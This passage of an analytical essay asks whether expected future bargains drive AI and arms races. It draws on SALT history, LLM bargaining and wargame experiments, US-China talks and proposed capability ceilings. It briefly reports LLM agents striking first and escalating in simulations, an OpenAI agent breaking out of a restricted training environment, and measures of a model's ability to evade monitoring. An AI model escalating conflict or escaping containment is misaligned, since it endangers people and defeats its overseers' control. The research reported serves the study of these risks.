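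The United States kept other bargaining chips instead of trading them away. It began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970. The first SALT agreements didn't limit these warheads, and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own. In 1973 Henry Kissinger supported a long-range cruise missile partly as a bargaining chip for later talks, but the armed forces came to value it, and the United States deployed it in the 1980s.

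Historians still dispute whether Safeguard changed Soviet policy. Soviet leaders argued in 1967 that missile defenses were harmless, and became more willing to limit them after the United States started building its own. But they may also have doubted that their own system would work, and Congress might have canceled Safeguard even without a treaty.

A superintelligence would have no armed forces that grew attached to a weapon, so it might find a bargaining chip easier to give up. It might not even need to build the weapon, because two AIs that can both forecast a weapons program could bargain over the plan.

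### Language models with vetoes and weapons

Experiments with AI models test parts of this problem separately. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have left every group better off than the fallback.

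Ali ran 60 games and compared two copies of the proposer in each. One copy saw how many groups would gain under each plan, and the other didn't. The copy with this information reached a deal that benefited everyone in 31 games, while the copy without it did so in only 6. Choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time.

The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and a group's representative always voted no when the group would lose points. This matches the argument for weighting by strength, which assumes that agents reject anything worse than their fallback. The proposers failed because they kept making offers that somebody was bound to refuse. Proposers and voters were copies of the same model, so even identical agents can fail to predict each other.

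An earlier study with GPT-4.1 compared voting rules. Under majority rule, the representatives passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. When everyone had to agree, they passed only two, and both benefited all three groups. A merger between two AIs also needs both to agree, so each AI's veto protects it, but they may miss deals that would benefit both. None of the representatives in the study could arm to improve their fallback.

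Language models often attacked when they could in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). The agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Conflict broke out in 65% of games when the agents couldn't communicate, in 42.5% when they could, and in every game when they knew it would end at a fixed time. In the basic version, some agents reasoned that they should strike first as a precaution, while others tried to keep the peace because they didn't know how long the game would last. Both sides attacked at once in nearly half the wars. The fear of being struck first resembles the rocket buyers' motive, although these agents had no deal to sign.

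*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlling eight countries quickly started an arms race, even from neutral starting conditions. Another 2024 study put models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are far behind the best systems of late 2026, and none could inspect a rival or make a promise it could not break.

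Models from different companies also behave differently. In a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in strategic games, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them badly, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) later tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises and found strong parallels with that study. Whether an AI arms before a bargain may therefore depend on how its developers trained it, as well as on what it would gain by arming.

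## Does the prospect of a later bargain drive states and AI companies to race?

Governments and companies decide how much to build long before any AIs could negotiate a merger. Suppose the United States and China expect to agree one day on who controls what, once AI can do nearly all the work that people do. If the terms will depend on each side's capacity at that time, then computing power, better models and military reach gained now will give a side a larger share later. A government has this incentive if it expects the settlement to reflect strength, even if it has never heard of a value handshake.

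### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if all of these are true:

1. The two sides eventually settle. If one takes everything, or they compete forever, nobody receives a negotiated share.
2. Strength at the time of the talks affects the terms. If both sides expect an even split, a moderate lead gains nothing.
3. Capacity gained now still gives an advantage when the talks begin.
4. The larger share is worth more than the race costs, including any added risk of disaster.
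5. The people who decide how fast to build expect a settlement and care about its terms.

Doubts about each step together greatly reduce the expected gain from arming. In the earlier example, weapons that raised one side's chance of victory from 60% to 70% brought it 8 more units out of 100. Suppose there is an even chance that the two sides settle and an even chance that strength then sets the terms, and that half of the advantage survives until the talks. The same weapons would then bring 1 more unit on average.

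A gain of 1% of all future resources could be far larger than today's whole economy, but whether it justifies a race depends on how much a government values resources on that scale. In the Forethought model, where utility is the logarithm of resources, moving from 5,000 to 5,100 of the 10,000 units adds so little utility that an extra 0.23% chance of ending up with a single unit would cancel the gain. A government with linear utility would accept an extra risk of nearly 2% of the same outcome. If racing makes people more likely to lose control of AI, a slightly larger share is a poor reason for a risk-averse government to race.

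People also disagree about how long a lead would last. The AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. The paper cites an analysis that puts the Chinese company Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of the American chipmaker Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that American export controls on chips have slowed China down, but that China will still end up with very powerful AI, even if it doesn't match America's. If so, a lead gained now would help only in talks that start fairly soon.

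A lead in AI must also translate into bargaining power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that it will. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should matter less. If these matter more than having the best model, a government that wants leverage should build factories and power plants before it trains larger models.

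The argument that a later bargain drives racing is weaker for companies than for states. Governments would probably negotiate any settlement between countries, so a company would gain only if its government passed on some of the benefit or if the company became powerful enough to take part itself. Companies also have reason to want better models without expecting a settlement, because better models already earn them money.

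### Statements that a lead gives leverage

Some officials and executives have said that being ahead helps in talks. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Bessent was explaining why China would talk, though, not what either country would get from the talks.

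In the same speech, Bessent gave another reason for wanting a lead: "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." In September, he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Someone who believes that falling behind would be a disaster wants to lead whether or not any talks are coming.

Chinese officials describe the talks differently. In May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together. Guo didn't mention an American lead, but governments rarely admit to negotiating because they are behind.

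Anthropic comes closest to stating the race-for-leverage argument. *2028* calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" to ensuring that democracies "can achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states". It also argues that the prospects for working with China on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the paper never specifies the terms, and it gives much more space to other reasons for wanting a lead. Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI would automate repression, hack foreign computer systems and strengthen its army. It also expects a close race to push companies to release models without enough testing. Tighter controls on Chinese companies would also help Anthropic commercially, even if the two countries never negotiated.

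The models of early deals only partly support the idea that a large lead helps talks. In Forethought's model, a large lead leaves much less to gain from agreeing. In Gan's model, however, close rivals find it harder to enforce a pause. A lead may therefore make a deal less valuable but easier to monitor.

### Gaining a lead and then offering a deal

Two widely read essays from 2024 proposed that the United States and its allies gain a lead first and then offer their rivals a deal. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use AI to achieve military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its strongest adversaries were better off giving up the contest and joining.

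In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested making China an offer once it was clear the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner hoped the offer would also prevent a desperate attack on American projects.

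Neither essay treats a larger share of a settlement as the main reason to race. Both favor taking the lead for security and to protect democracy, and present the deal as a way to use that lead. Even so, a rival that reads such a plan learns that waiting will bring it worse terms. In the earlier war example, Nash's rule gives the weaker side 42 of the 100 units when its rival has a 60% chance of winning. If the stronger side negotiates only after its chance reaches 95%, the weaker side gets 14. The weaker side would give up to 28 units to prevent that, so it has a strong reason to race or attack early. The weaker side also has to trust a promise that the leader could later break.

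Amodei's more recent essays keep the coalition but add limits on speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, making it "less and less attractive to be outside it". Joining would depend on meeting the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and not on strength, so a country wouldn't get easier terms just by building more. But denying chips to outsiders lowers what they can expect without a deal. A country that could make enough chips of its own would have less to lose by staying out, which gives it a reason to make them.

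By September, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that we "must slow the pace" of improvements in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. A follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Amodei still regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

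### Sabotage as a limit on leads

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, predicted that rivals would not let one country pull far ahead. They warned that a push for exclusive American control of advanced AI could provoke hostile responses and escalate to cyberattacks, according to AI News' *Eric Schmidt Warns Against ‘Manhattan Project’ for AGI Development*. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance by hacking the project or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers.

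This would reduce the incentive to build a very large lead. If rivals will disable any project that threatens to give one state a 90% chance of victory, that state gains nothing by trying to move from 80% to 90%. Forethought also sees an advantage in each side keeping a way to disable the other's systems, because either would then need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking a deal.

Smaller leads would still be worth pursuing, however, and the ability to sabotage a rival would itself improve a state's bargaining position. Under Nash's rule, a state that can destroy 20 units of its rival's output if talks fail gains 10 units in the deal. Both states would therefore arm, one by investing in cyberweapons and missiles and the other by hiding or fortifying its data centers.

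The scheme also depends on each side recognizing a bid for dominance in time and responding without starting a war. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the result a "profoundly uneasy balance" and argues for a treaty that would restrict AI development only when models came close to posing global threats.

### A laboratory owned by both sides

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want to remove the lead instead of deterring it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the United States should respond with collaboration. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed doing this through a shared lab.

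The argument starts from the danger that a country expecting to lose the race might attack while it still can. Disarmament would remove this danger, but both countries would give up the enormous benefits of AI's many civilian uses. Sharing models is much easier than sharing missiles, since anyone can copy software at almost no cost and still use the original. If each side always gave its best model to the other, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI.

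But either side could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the joint laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power that runs the models, because a good model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

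As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, neither country could improve its terms in a later settlement by building a better model. Factories, energy supplies and conventional forces could still affect those terms, so the countries might shift some of their competition to building those up. Each country would also be tempted to keep its most promising ideas and researchers at home.

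Getting the side with more chips to join is harder. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter export controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the same ratio applied to the chips that run models, an equal split would cut the American share of the two countries' total from about 92% to 50%. A government would be unlikely to agree if it expected strength to set the terms of a later deal, but it might if it mainly feared losing everything. In Forethought's model, a risk-averse party similarly gives up a good chance of winning for a guaranteed half.

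### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about how to divide what it produces. They agreed to hold formal discussions after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Before the September round, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that controlling AI required more time and that the two countries could start to create that time at that meeting.

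Trump and Xi instead agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might weaken American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

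These talks provide little evidence of a race to gain leverage. A test method or an emergency channel is useful to both sides, and a stronger country doesn't get more of it. Trump's reluctance in September counts slightly against the bargaining motive. A government that builds a lead to trade it for concessions should be willing to discuss terms, but Trump wanted to keep the lead. His reluctance could also be a negotiating position, or a decision to wait for a larger lead before making a deal.

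### Limits on capability

AI companies have started to discuss a different kind of agreement, in which everyone would stop at the same level of capability. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't.

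Unlike a division based on past capacity, such as a fishing quota that rewards whoever caught the most in earlier years, a common ceiling on model capability is no higher for a company that has built more. Slower companies can also catch up while the leader waits at the ceiling, so extra model capability brings no lasting advantage. Extra chips still might, because if the limit later rises, the company with the most computing power could reach the next one first. A ceiling on models alone may therefore lead companies to stockpile chips.

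The incentive also depends on how the companies measure capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity.

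The score reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which normally means a better model, but it scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

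Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third drawback is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

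Companies under a ceiling want to look weaker than they are, but they would want to look stronger if they used such measures to divide benefits. A government that expected both kinds of agreement would have to decide whether overstating or understating its strength was more useful.

### How to tell the motives apart

We can infer little about why states and companies race from the fact that they do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes its work in terms of commercial, national and human considerations. It argues that competition drives progress and gives people choice, and that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems" for their security. Amodei's September essay names commercial incentives and the fear that authoritarian governments will control AI. Prestige could also matter, as could a sincere belief that one's own values should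 shape the future. Panelists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating competition between the US and China as a simple or symmetric race.

These motives would lead to different behavior if the rivals could make reliable agreements.

| Main motive | If the rivals fix their future shares permanently | If both can verify a freeze at today's level |
|---|---|---|
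| A larger share in a later deal | Stops racing | Accepts if today's balance gives it good terms |
| Profit | Keeps building for its customers | Resists, unless it expects rivals to take its customers |
| Fear of attack | Slows once it trusts the enforcement | Accepts if it feels safe at that level |
| Prestige | Keeps trying to be first | Accepts more easily if it leads |
| Belief in its own values | Stops only if its share is large enough | Accepts more easily if it leads |

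Nobody has offered the United States or China a permanent division of future resources, so we can't observe how either would respond. The freeze is a weaker test, because a leader might accept it for several reasons.

How companies act when slowing down could hurt their business gives some evidence about whether they race for profit. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted training environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. Pachocki also published the company's scores although "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both remarks are consistent with worry about losing business to other laboratories. They don't rule out a concern with later bargains, since a company that expects to negotiate also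 loses something when it falls behind.

Timing could provide better evidence. If governments build to improve their terms, they should speed up when talks become more likely and slow down once the terms are final, much as surf clam fishers brought back idle boats before their quotas began. AI companies were already building very large data centers before the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold formal talks, so that decision can't have started the race. A vaguer expectation of a future settlement could have contributed, but its effect would be hard to detect because profit and fear were also motives throughout.

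What governments build and reveal could also help show whether they are seeking bargaining leverage. A state that wants leverage has to let its rival see its strength, while one that fears attack may hide its most important systems. Openness about military systems would be more informative than openness about commercial ones, because companies also advertise their models for profit. A government's willingness to trade capacity for concessions would be stronger evidence that it wanted leverage. A refusal to trade would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because governments can become attached to what they first built as a bargaining chip, as the United States did with its cruise missiles after the SALT talks.

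The most direct evidence would be a government asking for money on the grounds that a lead will bring better terms. The Nixon administration made that argument to Congress for the Safeguard missile defense system. Bessent's remark about staying ahead has similar logic, but he made it to a business audience, and the talks he was referring to were about safety, not the division of future resources.
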